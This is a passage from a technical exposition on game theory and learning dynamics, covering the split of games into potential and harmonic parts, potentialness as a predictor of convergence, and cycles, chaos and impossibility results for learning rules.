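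Commuting may also matter in practice. *Learning the identity* (2026) trained a small two-dimensional model with SGD and compared the result with the prediction of an effective potential. The prediction's accuracy seemed to depend on whether two covariance matrices in the problem commuted, but the paper does not establish why. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), most rigorous work on these steady states still replaces the discrete steps of SGD with continuous motion. Circulation among the weights is thus a firm prediction of the simplified models, but the evidence from real networks is much weaker. Even where circulation exists, the average update is still a gradient.

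### Momentum, missing variables and moving targets

Momentum also misleads an observer who does not record velocities. A damped pendulum swings through its lowest point many times, so its height rises and falls as if it had no objective, but its total energy, which includes the energy of motion, never rises. The recorded positions still show that a variable is missing, because the pendulum passes through the same position at different velocities. In a noiseless system with fixed rules, the velocity would be the same each time if the record included every variable that matters.

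Missing variables can also hide a current. Suppose the observer of the three-state ring sees only whether the system is in state 1. Entries into state 1 and exits from it must alternate, so their counts never differ by more than one, and the whole record has the same statistics forward and backward in time. *Algorithmic Approaches for Assessing Irreversibility in Time Series* warns that currents may vanish in a coarse record even when the underlying system has them. The measured irreversibility is therefore at best a lower bound on the true value.

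*Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents* (Martínez, Bisker and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem, and the ring shows why it can sometimes be solved. Stays outside state 1 last one, two or three steps with probabilities 0.286, 0.276 and 0.168. If the hidden chain were reversible, the square of the two-step probability could not exceed the product of the other two, but the square is 0.076 and the product is 0.048. The lengths of the stays are therefore enough to show that the chain is irreversible, provided that state 1 really is a single state.

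A system that follows a moving objective can look as if it has none. Suppose a system descends the gradient of ½|x − c|², where the target c travels around the unit circle once every 2π units of time. The system settles into a circular orbit of radius 0.71, 45 degrees behind the target. Its path alone is indistinguishable from that of a pure rotation.

An observer can distinguish a system that follows a moving target from one that rotates by starting several copies at the same moment from different states. Copies that follow the same target approach one another in straight lines, with the distance between them shrinking by a factor of 2.7 per unit of time, while copies of the rotating system stay the same distance apart. The observer can also fit a field to the velocities of all the copies at a single moment, and for the moving target this field passes the symmetry test.

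## Splitting a game into a shared objective and a circulating remainder

A game's payoff table specifies each player's objective, whereas recorded behaviour is only indirect evidence of what a system optimizes. But the table doesn't directly show how far a single function could replace those objectives. In matching pennies it can't replace them at all, while in the version where both players receive the same payoff it replaces them completely. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) gave a method for separating the part of a game that a single function can capture from the part it can't, for any game with finitely many players and actions. The method resembles the Helmholtz decomposition of a vector field but needs no boundary conditions.

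### Gains on a graph

A profile is a list of actions, one for each player. The method represents each profile as a point and joins two points with an edge if they differ in only one player's action. Each edge records that player's gain from the change, with the opposite sign for the reverse change. These gains determine the Nash equilibria.

In a potential game, some function φ of the profile changes along every edge by exactly the gain on that edge. Such a φ exists exactly when the gains around every closed loop sum to zero, like the work around a loop in a gradient field. In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed that it is enough to check the four-step loops in which two players each change their action and then change back. Two players with three actions each have nine such loops, of which four are independent.

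*Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to agents that compete to go first, such as vehicles at a junction without signals. Each agent announces a priority level, and agents with higher levels go first. In the smallest case, agents 0 and 1 each choose a low level (0) or a high one (1), and agent 0 goes first if they tie. An agent's payoff is 0 if it goes first and −1 if it goes second. In the table, 01 means that agent 0 chose low and agent 1 chose high.

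| Change | Move | Gain | Potential part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 → 01 | Agent 1 raises its level and goes first | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 01 → 11 | Agent 0 raises its level and wins the tie | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 11 → 10 | Agent 1 lowers its level and stays second | 0 | −½ | ½ |
| 10 → 00 | Agent 0 lowers its level and stays first | 0 | −½ | ½ |

The gains sum to 2, so this is not a potential game.

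### The closest shared function

The last two columns come from a least-squares fit, which chooses φ to minimize the sum of squared differences between the gains and the changes in φ. The remainder's flow into each profile must equal its flow out, since otherwise a small change to φ at that profile would improve the fit. On a single ring of four edges, a balanced flow is the same on every edge, so the remainder on each edge is a quarter of the loop sum, or ½ here. Subtracting it from the gains leaves changes of ½, ½, −½ and −½. Starting from 0 at 00, φ is therefore ½ at 01, 1 at 11 and ½ at 10.

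This φ is half the sum of the two levels and represents each agent's incentive to choose a higher level. The remainder, or harmonic part, is matching pennies with smaller stakes. Agent 0, who wins ties, gains ½ by matching agent 1's level, while agent 1 gains ½ by choosing a different one. In matching pennies itself, all four gains are 2, so the balanced flow accounts for all of them, leaving none to φ.

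Candogan and colleagues call a game harmonic if it has no potential part. At each profile, the gains from all the changes players could make individually sum to zero. If no player can gain by changing, none can lose either, so a pure Nash equilibrium (one without randomization) exists only where everyone is indifferent. A harmonic game always has a mixed equilibrium in which every player chooses uniformly at random. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) describes how, when one player has a reason to move toward a profile, others have a reason to move away from it. Under replicator dynamics, play keeps returning close to its start instead of settling.

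The closest potential game also helps locate approximate equilibria. If no payoff differs by more than ε between two games, an equilibrium of one is an approximate equilibrium of the other, in which no player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone. In the priority game, removing the harmonic part changes payoffs by ¼, so the bound is ½. The bound is loose here, because the potential game's equilibrium, 11, is also an exact equilibrium of the original game.

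### The part that no choice affects

A payoff table also contains amounts that depend only on what the other players do. These amounts cancel out of the gain a player gets by switching actions, and Candogan and colleagues call them the non-strategic part. This part equals each player's payoff averaged over that player's own actions, with the others' actions fixed.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the non-strategic part matters. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The gains around the loop of outcomes sum to 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 0, so this is an exact potential game. Its potential is 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect. If each player switches to the action that pays them more, the potential rises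 to its maximum, where both defect. Both are then worse off than if they had cooperated, because the potential omits the non-strategic part, which pays each player 4 if the other cooperates and 0.5 if the other defects.

A potential is thus a shared objective only in the sense that when one player alone changes strategy, the potential changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. It need not measure anyone's welfare. Candogan and colleagues prove that altering only the non-strategic part of a game, which leaves every player's incentives unchanged, can make the game's pure equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal profiles, those where no one can do better without someone else doing worse.

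### Potentialness as a predictor of convergence

In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) used the split to define a score called potentialness. It is the length of the potential part divided by the sum of the two parts' lengths, where the length of a flow is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all edges. Potentialness is 1 for a potential game, 0 for a harmonic one, and ½ for the two-agent priority game.

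Lin and colleagues instead use squared lengths, so the two papers' numbers are not directly comparable. In one of their examples, a junction with eight vehicles, the potential part has a share of 4/5, but the same game has a potentialness of 2/3.

Bichler and colleagues report a potentialness of 0 for matching pennies and 1 for the prisoner's dilemma. The Shapley game, a three-action game known for making learners cycle, scores 0.36, and James Jordan's family of matching-pennies variants ranges from 0 to 0.5. Battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues, scores 0.94, but this value depends on the payoffs. In the version that Candogan and colleagues use, the gains around the loop are −2, 2, −3 and 3, which sum to zero, so that version is an exact potential game.

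To test whether potentialness predicts convergence, Bichler and colleagues generated a million games for each combination of player and action numbers they studied, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1. They then simulated learners on games grouped by potentialness. All players started by choosing uniformly at random. In each round, a learner multiplied the probability of each action by an exponential of its expected payoff, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. A run counted as converged if, within 2,000 rounds, every player's payoff came within a relative gap of 10⁻⁸ of the payoff from their best available reply.

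Learning rarely converged in games with a potentialness below 0.4 and mostly converged in those above 0.6. These results cover only games with at least one strict equilibrium, where any player who switched strategy alone would do worse. The restriction makes sense because this learning rule can settle only at strict equilibria, which are always pure, but it means that "converged" excludes any approach to a mixed equilibrium. Random starting points gave the same average relationship, though games with similar potentialness differed widely in how often learning converged. Potentialness therefore predicts the average convergence rate across many games better than it predicts convergence in a particular game.

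The score also depends on the size of the game. If payoffs are independent and random, the expected squared length of each part is proportional to its number of dimensions. By the formulas of Candogan and colleagues, a game with two players and three actions each has 8 potential dimensions and 4 harmonic ones, which gives a typical potentialness of about 0.59. A game with four players and seven actions each has 2,400 potential dimensions and 5,832 harmonic ones, which gives about 0.39. A score of 0.4 is therefore low for the small game but ordinary for the large one, so it is safer to compare games of the same size. Bichler and colleagues found that the link between higher potentialness and more strict equilibria also held among games of the same size.

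They also studied auctions and contests, where sellers and bidders increasingly rely on learning software. The learners converged in first-price and second-price auctions and in Tullock contests, where the chance of winning is proportional to spending. The learners failed to converge in the all-pay auction, which had the lowest potentialness and in which even the losers pay their bids.

The first-price and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts. To see why with two bidders, let a be a bidder's own bid and b the rival's. The winner pays a in the first-price auction and b in the second-price auction, so switching from first-price to second-price adds a − b to the winner's payoff and nothing to the loser's. For either bidder, the change in payoff is ½|a − b| + ½a − ½b. The first term is the same for both bidders, the second depends only on the bidder's own bid, and the third depends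 only on the rival's. None of these terms contributes to the harmonic part, which must therefore come from the rule for who wins.

In another experiment, Bichler and colleagues changed the relative weight of the two parts within each auction or contest. Learning began to converge above a threshold that differed between games and coincided with the appearance of a strict equilibrium. In these games, potentialness may only indicate whether a strict equilibrium exists, which one could check directly. The random games are better evidence that potentialness adds information, since all those in the convergence test had a strict equilibrium.

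Uncertainty about rivals can raise potentialness. When each bidder knew only their own valuation of the prize, potentialness increased with the number of possible valuations. With two or four possible valuations, even the all-pay auction had a pure equilibrium, and the learners found it. To keep the calculation manageable, this analysis covered only two bidders with at most four valuations and four bids, and only strategies in which a bidder never bids less for a higher valuation.

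### A harmonic part without cycles

Players need not go in circles when a game has a nonzero harmonic part, as priority games show. When an agent's payoff is minus the number of conflicting agents that go before it, Lin and colleagues find that the squared length of the harmonic part is proportional to the number of conflicts. The squared length of the potential part is proportional, with the same constant, to the number of conflicts plus the number of pairs of conflicts that share an agent. The eight-vehicle junction has 16 conflicts and 48 such pairs, so the ratio of harmonic to potential squared length is 16 to 64.

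Changing the payoffs cannot remove the harmonic part. Suppose N agents all conflict with one another, a fixed order breaks ties, and there are at least three levels. Lin and colleagues prove that every nonconstant payoff that depends only on rank leaves at least 1/N of the squared incentives in the harmonic part, and that payoffs that fall by an equal amount per rank leave exactly 1/N. For eight agents with continuously adjustable priorities, the harmonic share is 12.5% with equal steps, 14% if the payoff is minus the square of the number of agents ahead, and 35% if only first place matters. The conditions are needed, since with two levels and seven agents, another payoff leaves a very slightly smaller harmonic share than equal steps.

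Changing the tie rule can shrink the harmonic part more. If a fair coin decides ties in the two-agent game, the gains around the loop become ½, ½, −½ and −½, and the harmonic part vanishes. With three levels and equal steps, breaking ties at random cuts the harmonic part's squared length to a quarter.

Yet with fixed ties and any payoff that falls with rank, every path of strictly improving moves ends. Raising one's level never worsens one's rank, so any move that improves the payoff must raise the mover's level. The sum of the levels therefore rises with each improving move, and it cannot rise forever. This sum is an ordinal potential, a shared function that rises whenever a player's move improves their payoff, though not by the same amount as the payoff. At the eight-vehicle junction with three levels, no improving path is longer than 16 moves.

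This guarantee is fragile. In the two-agent game, the last two moves of the loop have a gain of exactly zero, so agents that sometimes switch between equally good levels can go around the loop indefinitely, as Lin and colleagues point out. If choosing the high level carries a fee of 0.01, the four gains become 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01. Every profile then has exactly one improving move, and these moves lead around the loop forever. The fee leaves the harmonic part unchanged and lowers potentialness only from 0.5 to about 0.495, but play that always stopped now never stops. With a fee of 0.5, the game has no potential part left and is matching pennies at a quarter of the usual stakes.

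Lin and colleagues prove that if payoffs fall in equal steps and a fixed order breaks ties, an arbitrarily small fee removes every pure equilibrium whenever at least two agents conflict. Potentialness measures the sizes of the gains from moves, but whether a sequence of improving moves ends depends on the signs of those gains. A fee or subsidy can also bring the potential share arbitrarily close to 1 without changing the harmonic part.

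### What noisy learners reveal

The harmonic part becomes visible when agents respond to the size of a gain as well as its sign. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is that action's payoff and β is how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and at large β it is nearly always a best reply.

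In a potential game, this process satisfies detailed balance, and its steady state gives each profile a probability proportional to e^(βφ). For any finite game in which all players have the same number of actions, Lin and colleagues calculate what happens at small β, when each agent is equally likely to be next:

- The probabilities are still proportional to e^(βφ), with errors only of order β².
- The net current along each edge is proportional to β times the harmonic flow.
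- Entropy production is proportional to β² times the squared length of the harmonic part.

An observer who records only how often each profile occurs would therefore see almost the same frequencies as in a potential game. In the two-agent game, the current is about β/32 per edge and entropy production about β²/16 nats per step. At β = 0.1, it would take roughly 29,000 steps for the net number of moves in the direction of the loop to reach three standard deviations above zero.

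Lin and colleagues checked the entropy formula on 284 games, including some with entirely random payoffs, and found errors of at most 0.12%. They computed the steady states exactly instead of simulating them and kept β very small. The formula fails at larger β. At the eight-vehicle junction, entropy production was 99% of the predicted value at β = 0.1, 42% at β = 1 and 3% at β = 8.

The amount of circulation depends on the size of the harmonic part, not its share. If one of eight agents conflicts with each of the other seven and there are no other conflicts, the potential share is 4/5, the same as at the eight-vehicle junction. But the junction has 16 conflicts instead of 7 and produces 16/7 times as much entropy. Four separate pairs of conflicting agents produce the least entropy of the three, although their potential share is only ½.

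### How the weights affect the split

Least squares requires choosing a weight for each edge. Candogan and colleagues weight all edges equally, while *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* (Lim, 2015) allows any positive weights. The weights don't change the loop sums, so they don't affect whether a game has a harmonic part, but they do affect φ and the size of the harmonic part.

Suppose agent 1 in the two-agent priority game reconsiders three times as often as agent 0, with every payoff unchanged. Lin and colleagues show that the φ describing the steady state at small β weights each edge by how often its agent reconsiders. The harmonic part becomes ¼ on agent 1's edges and ¾ on agent 0's, and φ, the closest shared objective, changes from 0, ½, 1 and ½ to 0, ¾, 1 and ¾.

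Changing the weights on actions can remove the potential part entirely. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has unequal stakes, so that paper beats rock for 3 points, rock beats scissors for 6, and scissors beat paper for 9. Against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, rock and scissors each earn 1 on average and paper earns −2. With equal weights, these averages make up the potential part, and potentialness is 0.22 (the potential part's share of the squared norm is 1/13). In equilibrium, players choose rock half the time, paper a third and scissors a sixth, and every action earns zero on average against that mix. If the actions are weighted by these probabilities, the game is entirely harmonic.

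*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) uses this broader, weighted definition of a harmonic game, which includes every two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) notes that potential and harmonic games remain perpendicular complements under a suitable inner product, the rule that measures lengths and angles between games. A claim that a game is "22% potential" is therefore incomplete without the weights used. If the weights come from the learning process, as with the agents that reconsider at different rates, that is a reason to prefer them. Otherwise, using equal weights is a convention.

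### Conflict and common interest

Another method splits any two-player game into a common-interest game, in which both players get the average of their original payoffs, and a zero-sum game, in which each player gets half of their own original payoff minus half of the other's. Candogan and colleagues object that this split can show conflict where there is none. Suppose each player gets 1 for one action and −1 for the other, whatever the opponent does. Neither player's action affects the other's payoff, so the game is an exact potential game, but the split still assigns half of each player's incentive to the zero-sum game.

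*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) develops a more careful version. According to *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022), this version has a third part for games that are equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. Once the non-strategic part of such a game is removed, each player's payoff depends only on their own action, so the example belongs in this third part.

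This version splits the two-agent priority game differently. The game's harmonic part is its zero-sum part, its common-interest part is zero, and its potential part falls entirely in the third category. The agents' choices increase a shared function, the sum of their levels, because each agent wants a higher level for itself, even though the agents have no common interest.

*Separable Games* (Arditti, Como and Fagnani, 2020) shows that, in games with more than two players, the potential and harmonic parts can contain interactions between players that are hidden in the original game.

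A game's behaviour cannot be predicted by adding up the behaviour of its parts. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past actions. Chen and colleagues note that fictitious play converges in every two-player potential, harmonic, zero-sum and common-interest game. It also converges in any weighted combination of a game's potential and harmonic parts, if the game is equivalent to a zero-sum or common-interest game. But it fails to converge in the Shapley game, even though it would converge in each of that game's parts alone.

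## Predicting whether learners in a game settle, cycle or become chaotic

How players' strategies change over time depends on how the players learn as well as on the game's payoffs. In matching pennies, modest changes to one standard learning rule make the players circle the equilibrium, spiral away from it, converge to it or drift toward pure strategies.

### Regret

The usual measure of a learner's success in a repeated game is regret, which is the total payoff the best single action would have earned against the other players' actual moves, minus the total the learner earned. A learning rule is called no-regret if its regret, divided by the time elapsed, shrinks to zero.

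Exponential weights is the best-known rule of this kind. The player scores each action by the total payoff it would have earned so far, then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(score). In continuous time, these probabilities follow replicator dynamics. Bichler and colleagues simulated the rule in discrete rounds.

The regret of exponential weights never exceeds ln n, where n is the number of actions. To see why, let Φ be the logarithm of the sum of the e^(score) terms. Each score rises at the rate of its action's current payoff, so Φ rises at the average of these payoffs, weighted by the actions' probabilities. The player earns this same average, so the player's total payoff equals the rise in Φ. Since Φ starts at ln n, when all scores are zero, and is never below the highest score, the player earns at least the best action's total minus ln n, however the others behave.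 *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) gives this bound, which is about 0.69 for two actions.

Exponential weights belongs to a family called follow-the-regularized-leader. At each moment, the player chooses the mixed strategy x that maximizes total past payoff minus a penalty h(x). The penalty prevents abrupt jumps to the action with the highest past payoff. Setting h(x) = Σ xₐ ln xₐ gives exponential weights, and h(x) = ½|x|² gives a form of gradient ascent. In continuous time, regret is at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of h.

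These guarantees hold in every game, but they apply to each player separately. Each player's Φ accounts only for that player's own earnings, and no function of the joint state has to improve. Low regret is also a weak standard. Legacci and colleagues cite an example in which players always have negative regret yet play only strictly dominated actions, those that some other action would beat whatever the opponents did.

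### Why matching pennies never settles

Let x be Even's probability of heads and y be Odd's. Heads earns Even 4y − 2 more than tails, and earns Odd 2 − 4x more, so replicator dynamics are

x' = x(1 − x)(4y − 2), y' = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x).

The quantity Q = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant. The rate of change of ln Q is

(1 − 2x)(4y − 2) + (1 − 2y)(2 − 4x) = −2(1 − 2x)(1 − 2y) + 2(1 − 2x)(1 − 2y) = 0.

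Q has its maximum, 1/16, at the equilibrium x = y = ½, and is zero on the edges of the square of possible strategies. The points where Q takes any given value in between form a closed loop around the equilibrium. No loop contains a rest point, so play follows the loop back to exactly where it started. If Even begins at 90% heads and Odd at 50%, each player's probability swings between 10% and 90%, and one loop takes about 8 units of time. Both players' regret stays below a fixed bound.

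With more actions or players, a constant quantity usually doesn't constrain a trajectory enough to make it return exactly to its start. Poincaré recurrence, in which almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often, follows from two facts together.

In every game, any region of score space keeps its volume as it moves. The payoff of each of a player's actions depends only on what the others do, so a player's scores have no direct effect on their own rates of change. The Jacobian of the score dynamics therefore has zeros on its diagonal, which makes the divergence zero. Constant volume does not guarantee that the scores return near their starting values, because they can diverge to infinity, as they do when play converges to a pure equilibrium.

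The second fact, a conserved quantity, prevents this. In matching pennies, a fixed positive Q keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1, so the gaps between scores stay bounded. A region that keeps its volume as it moves through a bounded space must eventually overlap one of its earlier positions. Tracing the overlap back in time shows that some states that start in the original region return to it. Repeating the argument for ever smaller regions shows that almost every starting state is recurrent.

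*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved recurrence for follow-the-regularized-leader in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, where every action has positive probability. The players may use different penalties, and the result extends to networks of players in which neighbours play zero-sum games. Without a fully mixed equilibrium, a zero-sum game can have a strict pure equilibrium at which learners settle.

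Legacci and colleagues extended recurrence to harmonic games, where a shared function captures none of the incentives. They found that replicator dynamics preserve volume under the Shahshahani metric exactly when the game is harmonic. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* then covered the whole family of learning rules and the broader, weighted class of harmonic games. For exponential weights, the conserved quantity is a product of all the players' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors game with stakes of 3, 6 and 9, the exponents are the equilibrium probabilities. But in potential games, the same learners converge.

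### Averages that converge while play does not

In matching pennies, Even's log-odds of heads, ln(x/(1 − x)), change at the rate 4y − 2. They return to their starting value after one loop, so the average of 4y − 2 over the loop is zero and the average of y is exactly ½. When the players start at 90% and 50%, the log-odds stay between −2.2 and 2.2. The average of y up to time T is therefore within 1.1/T of ½, even though y keeps swinging between 10% and 90%.

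Something similar holds in every two-player zero-sum game. If the players' regrets add up to R after time T, neither can gain more than R/T by deviating from the pair of average strategies. Under no-regret learning, R/T shrinks to zero, so the averages approach equilibrium even if the strategies themselves don't. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists results in which averages converge while play is periodic, recurrent, divergent or chaotic, so a plot of averages can't show that learners have settled.

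In other games, even the averages may fail to reach a Nash equilibrium. The frequencies of each combination of actions are still guaranteed to approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, where no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that people often credit no-regret learning with reaching the stricter correlated equilibria, where players would not deviate even after learning their assigned action.

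### Finite steps, extrapolation and noise

Real learners update in steps. With the penalty ½|x|² and steps of size η, each player in matching pennies adds η times the payoff advantage of heads to its probability of heads. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* shows that each joint step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 16η². With η = 0.01 and a start 0.05 from the centre, play spirals out to a distance of 0.5 in about 2,900 steps, or 18 turns. Eventually it hits the edge of the square and cycles through best responses forever. A smaller η slows the spiral without stopping it. At η = 0.001, the distance grows by only 1.3% per turn, so the loops would look closed in a short simulation.

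Extrapolation makes play spiral inward instead of outward. Each player takes a provisional step, then updates from the original position using the payoffs at the provisional strategies. In matching pennies, this multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by 1 − 16η² + 256η⁴ at each step, which is less than 1 for any η below ¼. At η = 0.01, play moves inward about as fast as it moved outward without extrapolation. Because the distance to equilibrium falls at every step, it is a strict Lyapunov function for these learners. The continuous-time learners have no such function, although their payoffs are the same.

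*No-regret learning in harmonic games* proves that extrapolated learners converge to the set of Nash equilibria in every harmonic game if their learning rates are small enough, and that each player's regret stays bounded. An "optimistic" variant needs only one payoff lookup per round because it reuses the payoffs from the last provisional step. The theorem requires players to know exactly what each of their actions would earn against the others' mixed strategies. Legacci and colleagues report that without this information, the optimistic form of exponential weights diverges in zero-sum games.

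In matching pennies under replicator dynamics, random errors in the payoffs instead tend to move play outward. Without noise, Q stays constant. Suppose shocks add a variance of s² per unit of time to each player's log-odds. The shocks average zero, but −ln Q is a convex function of the log-odds, so they raise it on average. The rate of increase is s²(x(1 − x) + y(1 − y)), which is positive everywhere inside the square.

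*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* proves that this tendency holds in any game and at any noise level. Every player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time, and if play converges, the limit is a pure Nash equilibrium. Play therefore cannot converge in a harmonic game. It reaches the neighbourhood of the boundary in finite expected time, but its expected time to leave is infinite. Individual runs can still return to the interior, and no part of the boundary attracts play permanently.

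These results assume that noise enters through the scores. In two older models, noise instead affects reproduction or the imitation of other players, and it alone can make a pure strategy stable.

### Shapley's six-step cycle

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley showed that even the averages can cycle forever. In one version of his game, two players choose among three actions arranged in a ring. The first player gets 1 if the actions match, and the second gets 1 for choosing the action just after the first player's. All other payoffs are 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose uniformly at random, which earns each of them ⅓ on average.

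From (1, 1), the second player gains by moving to 2, and the first then gains by moving to 2 as well. Play continues in this way through (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 1) back to (1, 1). At each of these six profiles, one player earns 1 and the other earns 0, so their total payoff is 1, compared with ⅔ at the equilibrium.

Under fictitious play, each player switches only when the new action's score catches up with the old one's. In continuous time, these switching times make each stay as long as the stay just before it and the stay three before it combined. Stays therefore grow by a factor that approaches 1.47, and each lap of six stays takes about 9.9 times as long as the previous lap. When a lap ends, it makes up about 90% of the history, so the averages keep moving. In matching pennies, fictitious play produces laps of constant length, so each new lap affects the averages less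 than the last.

In Shapley's game, the average strategies approach a fixed six-sided loop from many starts. When time is rescaled, this loop is a limit cycle. The loops in matching pennies are not limit cycles, because each has other closed loops arbitrarily close to it and does not attract them.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a general test for such cycles. Between switches, scores change at constant rates, so the scores at one switch are a matrix times the scores at the previous switch. Multiplying these matrices over a whole lap gives the matrix for the lap. The cycle is stable if this matrix has a single largest eigenvalue that is real and greater than 1, and if play starting from its eigenvector makes the switches in the right order, with positive time between them. In the version of Shapley's game above, this eigenvalue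 is 9.9, which is the growth factor from one lap to the next. For a cycle of length four, such as the one in matching pennies, the matrix for the two players' scores has no eigenvalue greater than 1. The players may follow such a cycle indefinitely, but it does not attract nearby play.

They also prove that a cycle is stable under this rule exactly when it is stable under replicator dynamics. When scores are far apart, exponential weights put nearly all the probability on the best action, so the two rules move almost identically. Replicator dynamics then pass close to each of the six profiles in turn and stay longer each time.

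Sometimes we can tell that a cycle is stable just from which moves each player prefers, without knowing the sizes of the payoffs. This works when the cycle has more than four profiles and every move out of it would make the player who moves worse off. Shapley's game has such a cycle, as does a smaller example by James Jordan, in which three players have two actions each and every player gains by choosing differently from the next. Checking a given cycle is quick, but finding one may take a long search.

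### Cycles in random games

*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) counts cycles in two-player games with n actions per player and random payoffs. The players take turns choosing the best reply to the other's current action. With no ties, each action has one best reply, so every sequence of replies eventually repeats. The shortest possible cycle is a pure Nash equilibrium, where neither player changes action.

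| Relation between the players' payoffs | Pure equilibria | All cycles, including equilibria | Length of the longest cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 on average | about ½ ln n | of order √n |
| Zero-sum | almost never any | about ½ ln n | of order √n |
| Identical | about n/2 | about n/2 | 2 |

All entries are for large n. With independent payoffs, the number of pure equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37% of large games have none. Even games with a million actions have only about 7 cycles in total. In zero-sum games, the chance of a pure equilibrium falls quickly as the number of actions grows, and is about 1 in 9,200 with ten actions per player.

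These counts describe a rule that always switches to the best reply, but they also help predict how less extreme rules behave. Karelas and colleagues cite simulations by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer in which best-reply cycles predicted whether fictitious play, replicator dynamics and several other rules converged. They also cite a result for games in which the players' payoffs at each outcome are identical with probability p and otherwise independent. For any fixed p above zero, best replies in a large game reach a pure equilibrium with high probability. A small amount of common interest can therefore stop the cycling in a large game.

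### Chaos

Recurrent play can be periodic or chaotic. In matching pennies, the state has two dimensions and a conserved quantity confines it to a closed curve, so play cycles. Rock-paper-scissors between two learners has a four-dimensional state, with two dimensions for each player. One conserved quantity reduces the four dimensions to three, which is enough to allow chaos.

In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found such chaos in learners following replicator dynamics in rock-paper-scissors with a payoff for ties. In the zero-sum case, one player gains ε from a tie and the other loses ε. At ε = 0 the motion combines regular oscillations, but for other values some starting states lead to chaos. The fully mixed equilibrium remains, so the recurrence theorem still applies and play returns close to its start infinitely often. However, small errors in measuring the current strategies soon make it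 impossible to predict when it will return. The players' average strategies over time still converge to equilibrium because the game is zero-sum.

Milionis and colleagues cite numerical studies that suggest chaos is typical in complicated games. They also cite a proof that replicator dynamics in two-player games can be arbitrarily complex and can reproduce the Lorenz system, a classic example of chaos from weather research.

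### Why no natural rule always reaches equilibrium

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no learning rule in a broad class, called uncoupled rules, always finds a Nash equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. The theorem does not assume that players try to improve their payoffs.

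One proof uses Jordan's three-player game, where each player gains by choosing a different action from the next player, and the equilibrium is for everyone to choose between their two actions with equal probability. The proof also covers nearby games, in which the two kinds of mismatch have slightly different payoffs.

1. A player mixes only when indifferent between actions, so player 3's payoffs determine player 1's equilibrium strategy. A small change to player 3's payoffs moves that strategy from ½ to some nearby value z and leaves the other two players at ½.
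2. If the rule always converges, the new equilibrium (z, ½, ½) must be a rest point in the changed game, and player 1 does not move there.
3. Player 1's adjustment cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 does not move at (z, ½, ½) in the original game either. This holds for every z near ½.
4. A small change in player 1's strategy therefore has no effect on player 1's own velocity, and the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian at the equilibrium is zero. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3.
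5. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that use only the current strategies, and it requires all the eigenvalues at the equilibrium to have negative real parts. In Jordan's game, the argument does not exclude a rule whose eigenvalues at the equilibrium are all zero. Such a rule would have to converge more slowly than exponentially.

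The result also does not apply when players know that their game belongs to a special class, such as zero-sum games, where each player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's. Randomness can also help players reach equilibrium. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies rules that use chance, and Milionis and colleagues report that one such rule almost surely converges to approximate equilibria.

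In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), Milionis and colleagues drop the restriction to uncoupled rules and consider any continuous, deterministic rule without memory, even one that uses every player's payoffs. Using Conley's definition of recurrence, which allows arbitrarily small nudges, they show that in some games no such rule has exactly the Nash equilibria as its recurrent states.

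The proof uses a game with three actions per player whose equilibria form a closed loop. If the loop contained all the recurrent states, the motion would continuously shrink the whole space of mixed strategies into a thin tube around the loop. This is impossible because the space has no holes, the tube has one through the middle, and continuous motion of this kind can't create a hole. Some recurrent states must therefore lie outside the loop. A version for approximate equilibria holds for a set of games with positive volume, with errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

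The 2022 paper overstates this result by describing it as proof that, in some games, every rule has starting points from which it never reaches an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, give a simple counterexample. A rule that picks one equilibrium and moves straight toward it from every starting point will always reach it.

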